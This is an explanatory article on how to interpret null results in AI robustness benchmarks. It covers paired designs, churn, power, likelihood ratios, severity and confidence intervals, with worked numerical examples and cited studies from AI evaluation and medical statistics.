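# When a Null Result Shows That an AI System Is Robust: Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence in Benchmark Studies

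## Robustness benchmarks and null results

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks, on which researchers score an AI system. In a robustness benchmark, they score the same system twice, once on the original items and once after a perturbation, which is a change that should not affect the right answer. They may add typing errors to the questions, reorder the answer options, or change the software around the model. A drop in the score means the system is sensitive to the perturbation. When the score barely changes, researchers often conclude that the system is robust.

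A null result is an estimated effect that is not statistically significant or is close to zero. Researchers who infer robustness from one are claiming invariance, which means that a perturbation changes a stated measure, such as the share of right answers, by no more than a stated negligible amount. A null result alone does not establish this. A perturbation with no effect produces a null result, but a harmful one can too if the benchmark has too few items, or if the perturbation spoils some answers and corrects others. Many benchmark papers give readers no way to tell these cases apart. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

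### The paired design

Most robustness benchmarks start from an existing benchmark. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from eight public benchmarks using typing errors, split and merged words, stray characters around the prompt, added personas, and paraphrasing. It counted a perturbation as meaning-preserving if it neither changed the expected answer nor removed information needed to answer the question. A language model judged samples of the altered questions, three human experts checked the riskiest kinds, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Without such a check, a drop in the score is ambiguous, because a model may be right to change its answer if the question's meaning has changed.

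The design extends to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) paired each clean task with versions in which one piece of information was missing, irrelevant or false, for example in the user's request or in the description of a tool. The same grader scored the clean and altered versions. Some of the altered versions are perturbations only in a loose sense. When missing information made a task impossible to finish, the agent had to ask for that information, so the right course of action changed even though the goal did not.

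A study can also perturb something other than the items. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds. Scaffolds are programs that organise calls to a model, for instance by having a second call criticise the answer from the first.

Using the same items in both conditions makes the comparison more precise. Items vary in difficulty, so if each condition had its own random draw of items, luck in the draw would add to the difference between the scores. Sharing items cancels much of that luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) quantifies the gain for two models that each score about 50% on a 164-question exam. The difference between them must reach about 11 points to be significant if the analyst treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but about 8 points if the analyst compares them question by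 question.

A null result applies primarily to the perturbation as one team implemented it. Two studies of "typos" may have inserted different numbers of them in different places. Each study has so far written its own versions of perturbations, so their robustness figures are not directly comparable. *perturber* (2026), a software catalogue of 68 text perturbations in 11 families, is an attempt to standardize the definitions.

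### Three claims behind the word "robust"

Authors use null results to support claims of quite different strength. The most modest claim is that the system's average score over all the items is about the same with the perturbation as without it. Comparing the two scores gives direct evidence about this claim.

A more demanding claim is that the system gets the same items right. An unchanged average does not establish this, because items that go from right to wrong can offset items that go from wrong to right. Churn is the share of items whose result changes in either direction, and it can be large even when the average barely changes. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which studies the order of answer options in multiple-choice tests, therefore counts the questions that a change of answering method "broke" separately from those it "fixed". Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's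 results into a part that reflects differences in difficulty between items and a part that reflects different results on different versions of the same item. They ran each version only once, so the second part includes any randomness the model's answers would have shown without perturbation, and they treat it as an upper bound on the variation caused by the perturbations.

The strongest robustness claim is that no perturbation of a given kind makes the system fail, for example that no paraphrase of a question makes it answer incorrectly. An average over a sample of paraphrases is weak evidence for this, since one harmful paraphrase barely changes the average when many others are harmless. Romanou and colleagues come closer to testing the claim by reporting, for each group of perturbations, the drop from the original score to the lowest score in the group, but this covers only the perturbations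 they tried.

Romanou and colleagues' results also show that robustness to one kind of perturbation is a poor guide to robustness to another. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the score of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, fell by 0.38 points with paraphrases and 6.49 points with word-level changes such as typos. Tested only on paraphrases, the model would have looked robust. They note that the paraphrase effect may be small because the model is insensitive to rewording, or because the paraphrases, which another language model wrote, may have standardised the language and made the questions easier.

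### Effect, standard error, p-value, confidence interval and power

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that no hypothesis test is needed to establish the difference between two recorded scores on the items in a benchmark. Chance matters because a claim of robustness also covers questions that the benchmark does not contain. Kotawala and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore both treat the items as a random sample from a larger population of possible items, and the quantity of interest is the difference in that population. This assumption is generous, since Bean and colleagues found any random sampling of items in only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Miller also considers a second source of chance, the randomness in a model's answers to a given question.

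Five terms describe what a study can learn under this assumption. The effect is the score under the perturbation minus the score without it, in percentage points, so a loss is negative. The standard error is how far the estimated effect typically falls from the true effect by chance. It shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed, if the true effect were zero and every other assumption of the analysis held. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading the p-value as the probability that there is no effect. A large p-value means that the data would not be unusual if the true effect were zero,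 but they may not be unusual for many other effects either. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, concludes that ordinary p-value analysis can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the study, it contains the true effect 95% of the time. With enough items, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

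Power is the probability that a study finds a significant effect when an effect of a stated size exists. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues point out in *Replication of null results* that a study with 80% power for a certain effect will miss that effect one time in five. Studies with lower power will miss it more often, so small studies easily produce null results whether or not the effect is real.

### One result at four sizes

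Suppose a model scores 80.0% on a benchmark's 1,000 original items and 79.2% on the perturbed versions. It gets 740 items right both times and 148 wrong both times, while 60 go from right to wrong and 52 go from wrong to right. The effect is −0.8 points, and the churn, the share of items whose result changes, is 11.2%.

The standard error follows from these counts. Write n for the number of items, b for the number that go from right to wrong, and c for the number that go from wrong to right. Give each item a difference score: −1 if the model loses it, +1 if the model gains it, and 0 if nothing changes. The average of these scores is (c − b)/n, which is the effect. Squaring turns every −1 into +1, so the average of the squared scores is (b + c)/n. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

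variance = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²

Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average:

standard error = sqrt(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For 1,000 items, the standard error is sqrt(112 − 64/1,000)/1,000, or 1.06 points. The table applies the same formula to four benchmarks that differ only in size. The p-values come from dividing the effect by its standard error and comparing the ratio with a normal distribution.

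| Items | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Effect (points) | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15 | 13 | −0.8 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 52 | −0.8 | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 300 | 260 | −0.8 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 520 | −0.8 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The estimated effect is the same in every row, but it supports different conclusions depending on the number of items. With 250 items, the standard error is more than two and a half times the effect, so the result would be common if the perturbation did nothing and not unusual if it lowered the score by 4 points. With 10,000 items, the result is significant, so by the usual convention the study has found an effect and cannot report a null result. Yet this study also provides the best evidence that the loss is small, since a true loss of 2 points would very rarely produce an estimate as close to zero as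 −0.8. A reader who relied on significance alone would therefore call the model fragile based on the 10,000-item study and robust based on the 250-item study, which provides the weakest evidence in the table.

The formula requires the numbers of items lost and gained, which many papers leave out. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) describes the same gap in health research, where authors often report paired studies as if they were unpaired and readers cannot work out the standard error without further information. In the 1,000-item example, scores of 80.0% and 79.2% could result from 8 items lost and none gained, for a standard error of 0.28 points, or from 208 lost and 200 gained, for a standard error of 2.02 points. An analyst who treated the scores as coming from separate sets of items would get 1.80 points, well above the correct 1.06.

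The formula also has limits. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel, 2016) traces the interval built on it to the statistician Douglas Altman in 1991 and cites simulations in which that interval performs poorly with samples as small as 15. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Questions that share a passage of text are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score on one reading benchmark.

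Tests of agents often use few items because each run is long and expensive. Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. On one benchmark, Kimi-K3 scored 40.0% on the clean tasks and 39.0% on the perturbed ones, and they named it the most robust of the ten models there. Each task accounts for 4 points of the clean score. If each task counts as passed or failed, the clean score alone has a standard error of almost 10 points. The perturbed score comes from 300 runs, but these are twelve versions of the same 25 tasks, not 300 independent items. With so few tasks, a 1-point drop is compatible with both robustness and a substantial loss.

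### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The saying was in print in some form by 1888, and medical statisticians later used it to criticize this mistake. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one.

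The main example in Altman and Bland's "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. This gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by as much as they considered worthwhile. A test at the 5% level gives a significant result about that often when the treatments do not differ, so the null result was almost equally likely whether the treatments differed by that much or not at all. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

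Several such trials together can mislead a field. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect, but the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment because most of the trials had seemed to show no effect.

People still misread non-significant results as evidence of no effect. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review surveys of Australian university students in which 39% made this mistake when shown significance tests, and 13% when shown confidence intervals instead. Some AI benchmark researchers avoid it. Gringras distinguishes "no evidence of harm" from "evidence of no harm", and when changing from multiple-choice to open-ended questions lowered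 a factual-recall score by a non-significant 1.0 points, he stated that he had not established equivalence.

When someone claims that there is no evidence that A causes B, Altman and Bland advise first asking whether any data exist. If so, they suggest looking for an estimate of how large the effect could be, not just a p-value.

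## When failing to find an effect is evidence against it

Altman and Bland's slogan is a useful warning about small studies, but it is too strong as a general rule. People often learn that something is absent by looking for it and not finding it. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who checks the snow around a cabin, sees no bear tracks, and concludes that no bear has visited recently. A null result on a robustness benchmark can likewise be evidence that a perturbation does not harm the model, depending on how probable that result would have been if the perturbation were harmful.

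### The argument from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Textbooks treat this as a fallacy, since people may lack evidence because they have not looked for it. If no one has tested a model on misspelled questions, the lack of reports that typos hurt its performance is no reason to think it handles typos well.

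Some arguments of this form are good. They rely on the premise that if the claim were true, we would have evidence of it, which Stephens credits the philosopher Douglas Walton with identifying. If that premise holds and we have no such evidence, the claim is false. In empirical research the premise is seldom certain, because even a harmful perturbation sometimes gives a null result by chance. Stephens therefore restates the argument in terms of probability. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, also treat it probabilistically and conclude that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

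Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, finds the slogan's exact wording in an 1895 paper on glaciers, which attributes it to the geologist Dugald Bell. Yet two years later, Bell himself reasoned from absence. He argued that the sea had not covered the land where certain displaced boulders lay, because a sea at that level would have left traces "in innumerable localities all over the country", and geologists had found very few.

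### The likelihood condition

Let H be the hypothesis that a perturbation harms a model, and let E be the observation of a significant drop in its score. Write P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. Failing to observe E supports not-H exactly when

P(E | H) > P(E | not-H)

In words, a significant drop must have been more probable with a harmful perturbation than with a harmless one. This likelihood condition follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of H after researchers look for E and do not find it:

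P(H | not-E) = P(H) × P(not-E | H) / P(not-E)

The denominator is the overall probability of not finding E, which is the average of P(not-E | H) and P(not-E | not-H), weighted by the initial probabilities of H and not-H. P(not-E | H) is less than P(not-E | not-H) exactly when P(E | H) is greater than P(E | not-H). In that case, P(not-E | H) is also less than the weighted average, so the fraction is less than 1 and the probability of H falls. The derivation assumes only that H was initially neither certain nor impossible.

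A related identity shows that the two possible outcomes of a study cannot both support the same hypothesis:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

The probability of H before the study is a weighted average of its probability after finding E and its probability after not finding E. So if finding E would raise the probability of H, not finding E must lower it.

Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, broke this rule in 1942. He told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage on the West Coast was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he thought enemy agents were waiting to strike together. But if sabotage would have been evidence of a secret network, its absence had to be evidence against one. Warren may have been worried about a disciplined network in particular, and the absence of sabotage can make that more probable while making a network of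 any kind less probable. Suppose that a disciplined network, an undisciplined network and no network are equally probable at first, and that only the undisciplined one would commit small acts of sabotage. When none occur, the probabilities of a disciplined network and of no network each rise from one third to one half, so the probability of a network of either kind falls from two thirds to one half.

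Likewise, benchmark authors who would have blamed any drop in the score on badly written paraphrases cannot count a stable score as evidence of robustness.

The likelihood condition gives only the direction of the evidence. The likelihood ratio, P(not-E | not-H) / P(not-E | H), gives its strength. The essay *Absence of Evidence* puts the chance that explorers would have found unicorns, if there were any, at 99%. Not finding them is then 100 times as probable if unicorns do not exist as if they do. In the essay's more realistic example, an analysis by *The Economist* found no link between the spread of mobile internet or social media in a country and changes in its rates of suicide and self-harm. This result is evidence against social media being the main cause of the recent increases in those rates, but it may be weak evidence, because the analysis could have missed a real effect.

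If researchers were unlikely to find evidence whether or not H is true, the ratio is close to 1. According to Brewer, the philosopher Elliott Sober holds that the slogan is then technically false, but repeating it does little harm because the absence makes little difference.

The ratio is exactly 1 when the method of observation fixes the result in advance. Sober illustrates such selection effects with the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net. If small fish slip through the net, a catch with no small fish is equally probable whether the lake contains many of them or none. A benchmark that excludes every perturbed question the model answers with garbled text has a similar problem, since these may be the failures it was meant to detect. Stephens describes a friend who always covers up bear tracks. Someone who knows this learns nothing from clean snow about whether a bear has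 passed. Similarly, a spelling corrector that repairs questions before they reach a model would ruin a test of how the model itself handles typos.

Brewer argues that scientists can have good reasons to act on an absence of evidence even when it supports their conclusion only weakly. For example, older strata lack certain rocks, such as blueschist, and some geologists infer from this that plate tectonics started late in Earth's history, although erosion or other processes may have destroyed the rocks. Brewer defends the inference because it prompts research into whether the rocks would have survived. A weak null result is worth following up for the same reason, but that does not make it stronger evidence of robustness.

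### What a bare non-significant result is worth

Suppose a paper reports only that an effect was not significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is zero, the probability of this outcome is 95%. If the true effect has some stated size, the probability is one minus the study's power against that size. The likelihood ratio favouring no effect over the stated effect is therefore

likelihood ratio = 0.95 / (1 − power)

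The last column of the table applies this ratio for a reader who initially considers the two hypotheses equally probable.

| Power against the stated effect | Ratio favouring no effect | Probability of the stated effect after the null result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 46% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 34% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 17% |
| 95% | 19 | 5% |

The octreotide trial, which had 5% power, belongs in the first row. At 80% power, a common target, a null result is moderate evidence against the effect. A reader who first thought the stated effect was four times as probable as no effect would still give it a 46% probability after seeing the null result.

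The ratio depends on which effect size the analyst chooses as the alternative. For the model whose score fell from 80.0% to 79.2% on 1,000 items, with a standard error of 1.06 points, the study had 16% power to detect a true loss of 1 point, 47% for 2 points, 81% for 3 points and 97% for 4 points. The corresponding ratios are 1.1, 1.8, 5.0 and 28. The null result is therefore almost no evidence against a 1-point loss but strong evidence against a 4-point loss. Some papers report the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power. Here it is about 3 points at 80% power.

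This dependence lets an analyst make a weak study look strong. Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, describes a lawsuit over whether the epilepsy drug gabapentin increases the risk of suicidal behaviour. A defence expert reported 80% power, but only to detect a risk 3.18 times that on placebo, and chose that figure because it gave 80% power. The expert also took the baseline risk from trials of all epilepsy drugs, where it was more than four times as high as in the gabapentin trials. Greenland calculated that the power to detect a doubling of the risk was under 25% with the expert's baseline and under 10% with the gabapentin trials' baseline.

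The formula also ignores the size of the estimated effect, so a result that just misses significance counts the same as one very close to zero. Greenland gives a hypothetical trial in which 48 of 1,000 patients on a new treatment have an adverse event, compared with 32 of 1,000 on placebo. The p-value is 0.07 and the power to detect a doubled risk is over 85%, so the formula favours no effect over a doubled risk by more than 6 to 1. But the observed risk with the treatment is 1.5 times the risk with placebo, and the full data are 2.3 times as probable if the treatment doubles the risk as if it does nothing.

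The same reversal can happen on a benchmark. Suppose the 1,000-item study had found 66 items lost and 46 gained, a 2-point loss with a p-value of 0.06. Non-significance alone would favour no effect over a 3-point loss by 5 to 1, but the 2-point estimate is 3.8 times as probable under a 3-point loss as under no effect. Computing the Bayes factor from the estimate avoids this error.

Some analysts try to avoid choosing an alternative hypothesis by calculating the power to detect the effect they observed. Greenland points out that this "observed power" is just the p-value in another form and adds no information. It rises as the p-value falls, so the null results with the highest observed power have the most evidence against zero effect.

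### Severity

In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) describe their method, which uses the estimate and does not require a single alternative. Under this method, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a result less favourable to the claim if the claim were false. Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not the probability that the claim is true, so it requires no initial probabilities.

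The idea builds on the work of the statistician Jerzy Neyman. According to Mayo (2026), in *Power and Severity with nonsignificant results*, Neyman responded in 1955 to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's concept of "degree of confirmation" by calling it "a little rash" to become confident in a hypothesis just because a test had failed to reject it. He added that the situation would be very different if the test had, for example, more than 95% power to detect the discrepancy of interest.

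Mayo and Spanos replace the threshold for significance in Neyman's reasoning with the result that the study actually observed. For the claim that the true loss is smaller than m points, severity is the probability that the study would have shown a larger loss than it did if the true loss were m. With enough items,

severity = Φ((m − observed loss) / standard error)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table applies the formula to the two versions of the 1,000-item study.

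| Claim about the true loss | Severity after an observed loss of 0.8 points | Severity after an observed loss of 2.0 points |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than 1 point | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Smaller than 2 points | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Smaller than 3 points | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Smaller than 4 points | 0.999 | 0.97 |

Neither loss is significant, and the study's power is practically the same in both versions, but the smaller observed loss supports a tighter upper limit on the true loss. At a severity of 0.95, that limit is about 2.5 points, compared with about 3.7 points for the larger observed loss.

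Mayo and Spanos illustrate the misuse of null results with a fictional Ms Rosy, who tests whether an average exceeds 12. Her sample average is 12.3. With a standard error of 0.2, this is not significant, and she infers that any excess is at most 0.1. The severity of this claim is only 0.16, because if the true excess were 0.1, she would get a higher sample average than hers 16% of the time.

In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, Glymour objects that a fixed standard of severity does not become more reliable as samples grow. If the true loss is exactly 3 points, the severity of the claim that it is smaller than 3 is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, however many items the benchmark has. Researchers who require a severity of 0.95 will therefore accept this false claim in 5% of studies. Glymour concludes that the standard must rise with the sample size. However, the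 error rate stays at 5% as samples grow only when the true loss is exactly 3 points. If the true loss is 4 points, the chance of wrongly accepting "smaller than 3" is about 0.5% with 1,000 items and approaches zero as the number of items grows.

### Likelihood ratios and severity compared

In both approaches, the value of a null result depends on what the study would probably have shown if the effect were real. For likelihoodists such as Sober, evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and its strength depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. Mayo and Spanos instead assess a claim against all the ways it could be false. They ask how often the test would then have produced a result that fit the claim less well, so their assessment also depends on results that did not occur.

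Likelihoodist and severe-testing conclusions can appear to conflict, as they do for the study with a 2-point observed loss. A likelihoodist reports that a 3-point loss is better supported than no loss. A severe tester reports fairly good evidence, with a severity of 0.83, that the loss is smaller than 3 points. Both are right, because the best-supported value is 2 points, which is below 3 but closer to 3 than to zero. Mayo (2016), in a reply also titled *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, answers Greenland's example in a similar way, arguing that a null result from a test with high power against an effect justifies concluding that the true effect is smaller than that, but not that it is zero.

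Severity suits most robustness claims better than a likelihood ratio does, because those claims set a limit on a loss instead of choosing between two exact values. A likelihood ratio is more useful when two theories make definite predictions. Neither measure accounts for how plausible the harm was before the study, so readers who want the probability that a model is robust need to supply a prior probability and apply Bayes' theorem.

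### The objection that nobody can prove a negative

Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, so it is a mistake to reject all such inferences on the grounds that nobody can prove a negative. If "prove" means to establish with certainty, data cannot prove positive claims about effects either, because a significant drop can occur by chance.

The objection is correct that finite data cannot show an effect is exactly zero, because they cannot distinguish zero from a sufficiently small effect. Suppose a benchmark with a million items and 11.2% churn gives an estimate of exactly zero, with a standard error of 0.033 points. This result is only 1.05 times as probable under a true effect of zero as under a true loss of 0.01 points. A much larger benchmark could distinguish between these two hypotheses, but it could not distinguish zero from some even smaller loss. Researchers can sometimes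 establish that an effect is exactly zero by examining the mechanism instead. For example, if software removes extra spaces before a question reaches the model, adding spaces cannot affect the answer.

Robustness claims seldom require an effect of exactly zero. Mayo quotes the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who wrote in 1988 that researchers who claim there is no effect really mean that it is "negligible, or trivial". Cohen's procedure was to state the largest effect that counts as negligible, collect enough data for high power to detect it, and, if the result is not significant, conclude that the true effect is no larger. Equivalence tests also use such a limit, called the equivalence margin. With a severity of 0.999, the million-item study supports the claim that the loss is smaller than 0.1 points, though it cannot show that the loss is zero.

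The same observed loss of 0.8 points gives different upper limits on the true loss at other benchmark sizes. At a severity of 0.95, the limit is about 1.4 points for the significant result on 10,000 items but about 4.3 points for the non-significant result on 250 items.

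## Confidence intervals that include zero, and the smallest effect a benchmark can detect

A 95% confidence interval shows how large a loss or gain is compatible with the data. Readers often check only whether the interval includes zero, which is equivalent to a significance test at the 5% level. This check ignores the size of the losses in the interval, which matters most for a robustness claim.

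### Reading the whole interval

The table gives the intervals for the model whose score falls from 80.0% to 79.2%, at the same four benchmark sizes as before.

| Items | Estimated effect (points) | 95% confidence interval (points) | Includes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −0.8 | −4.9 to +3.3 | Yes |
| 1,000 | −0.8 | −2.9 to +1.3 | Yes |
| 5,000 | −0.8 | −1.7 to +0.1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.1 | No |

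The interval contains every true effect that a test at the 5% level would not reject. Zero may be one of them, but it has no special status. Someone who concludes from the 1,000-item study that the perturbation has no effect because the interval includes zero could equally conclude that it lowers the model's score by 2.9 points, because the interval also includes −2.9.

A robustness claim depends on the largest loss in the interval. With 250 items, that loss is 4.9 points, which would be serious on many benchmarks. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models that Kotawala examined in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of 12,032 questions. With 10,000 items, the largest loss in the interval is 1.5 points. A user who can tolerate a loss of 2 points therefore has good evidence of robustness from the two larger benchmarks but too little from the two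 smaller ones.

The best-supported value is the estimate, even when the interval includes zero, though such intervals are commonly misread as favouring zero. Here the estimate is a loss of 0.8 points, and support falls off towards the ends of the interval. In the 5,000-item study, the data are 4.2 times as probable with a true loss of 0.8 points as with no loss. A loss of 1.6 points is just as well supported as zero, since both are 0.8 points from the estimate.

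Another mistake is to draw separate confidence intervals around the original and perturbed scores and check whether they overlap. With 10,000 items, the interval is 79.2% to 80.8% for the original score and 78.4% to 80.0% for the perturbed score. These intervals overlap, but the item-by-item comparison shows a significant loss because it takes into account that the model answered the same items twice.

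To show that two models differ in robustness, a study has to test the difference between their losses. Finding a significant loss for one model but not the other is not enough. Suppose that on 1,000 items model A loses 2.4 points and model B loses 1.2, each with a standard error of 1.06 points. The loss is significant for A (p = 0.02) but not for B (p = 0.26), so a paper might call A fragile and B robust. But the difference between the losses is 1.2 points, and if the errors are independent, its standard error is √2 × 1.06, or 1.5 points. This gives a p-value of 0.42, so the study has not shown that the models differ. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned about this mistake in 2006.

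### What sets the width

When the effect is small, a 95% interval for a paired comparison extends about

1.96 × sqrt(churn / n)

on either side of the estimate, where n is the number of items and churn is a proportion. At 11.2% churn, an interval that extends 1 point each way requires about 4,300 items. At 2% churn, about 770 are enough. A perturbation that changes few results is therefore much cheaper to study than one that breaks many items and fixes about as many.

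The formula is unreliable for small benchmarks, so analysts often use the bootstrap instead, repeatedly resampling the observed items and recording how much the result varies. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warned against bootstrap intervals at that size. The accompanying software, evalstats, uses other methods for small samples and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

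Pairing can narrow the interval considerably. In 40 comparisons between models, Kotawala found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one to detect the same gap. Readers who have only the overall scores can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*: on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference between two models is close to the standard error of one model's score, sqrt(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a proportion. For the 1,000-item example, the rule gives 1.26 points, while the correct value is 1.06. The rule comes from comparisons of different models, and it overstates the uncertainty if a mild perturbation of one model's input changes fewer results, as it may.

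Confidence intervals should be wider when items are related, such as questions about the same passage. Miller accounts for this with clustered standard errors. For a paired comparison, the analyst subtracts the average difference from each item's difference, adds the results within each group of related items, squares the group totals and sums the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of items. For single-model scores, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on the reading benchmark DROP and raised it from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in many languages. Tripling the standard error reduces precision as much as discarding about eight ninths of the items.

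A simpler approximation multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of items in a group, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the difference scores within a group are. Suppose the 1,000-item benchmark has 100 passages with ten questions each, and the ICC is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, the standard error rises from 1.06 to 1.46 points, and the interval widens to −3.7 to +2.1.

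Even a small correlation among questions in the same group matters when groups are large. MMLU-Pro has 14 subject categories with about 859 questions each. For the fourth- and fifth-ranked models, Kotawala estimated an ICC of only 0.036, but this gave a design effect of 31.5. Detecting the 6.61-point gap between the two models would take 432 independent questions but 13,621 questions grouped in this way, more than the benchmark has. Such estimates are imprecise with only 14 categories, and they depend on how the analyst defines the groups.

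### Randomness in the items and in the answers

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* therefore divides the uncertainty in a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance, or data noise, comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have been easier or harder. Prediction variance, or prediction noise, comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. Averaging over several answers to each question reduces prediction noise but leaves data noise unchanged.

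In the paper's example, which uses the 164 questions of the programming benchmark HumanEval, either pairing or averaging alone reduces the difference needed for significance from about 11 points to about 8. Using both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. Each method does little by itself because pairing corrects only for an easy set of problems and averaging only for lucky answers.

In a robustness study, the data noise in the effect comes from differences between items in how the perturbation affects them. If the perturbation does nothing to any item, all the variance comes from randomness in the answers, which can be reduced by averaging several answers per item. With ten answers per item in each condition, the standard error in the 1,000-item example would fall from 1.06 to 0.33 points, about the same as with 10,000 items and one answer each. If half the variance came from real differences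 between items, the standard error would fall only to 0.78, and if all of it did, the standard error would not fall at all. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that prediction noise, the randomness in the answers, usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons of models, so collecting repeated answers is often worthwhile.

Miller warns against replacing repeated sampling with a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so the prediction variance falls to zero. But the model is now always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, which raises the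 data variance to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Changing the temperature can also change the average score.

### Repeated runs are not a sample of items

Some papers run a benchmark a few times and base their intervals or tests on the spread of the resulting scores. That spread reflects prediction noise but not data noise, because every run uses the same items.

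Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, used this design to support a null result. They gave language models puzzles that require tracking a changing state exactly, such as finding a series of swaps that sorts a list. In one condition, they encouraged the models to reason longer and more carefully. On the harder puzzles, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points across twelve models. None of the gains was significant, and an equivalence test, which is used to show that an effect is negligible, appeared to show that the effect was at most 5 points.

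The main set had 5,000 puzzles, but these tests used only three scores per condition, from three runs at temperature zero. Guo and colleagues explain that their random seeds had no effect at this temperature and the runs differed because of uncontrolled variation in servers and hardware. The spread between runs therefore measures how much a score might change if someone reran the same puzzles, but not how much the effect might change with other puzzles.

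If the hardware were perfectly consistent, all three runs would give the same score. The spread between them would be zero, so the interval for the effect would have no width, even if the benchmark had only ten puzzles.

Guo and colleagues call their equivalence claim "suggestive" and note that a paired test on the individual puzzles would be stronger and require no further model calls. They could not run it because they had not linked each puzzle's results across conditions. Even that test could miss some uncertainty. The runs varied about as much as runs of 600 independent puzzles would, which suggests that server conditions affected many puzzles at once. A complete analysis would have to account for both variation between puzzles and these shared shifts.

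### Uncertainty that more items do not remove

Researchers also choose a prompt, and often a judge, which is a language model that grades the answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows why ordinary confidence intervals can be too narrow when a study uses only one prompt and one judge. Adding items makes the estimate for that prompt and judge more precise, but it does not show what result another reasonable prompt or judge would have produced.

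Messing tested this on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. Intervals computed from one judge and one prompt were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000, the nominal 95% intervals had narrowed around the wrong value and contained the target only 78% of the time. In applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included variation between prompts and judges.

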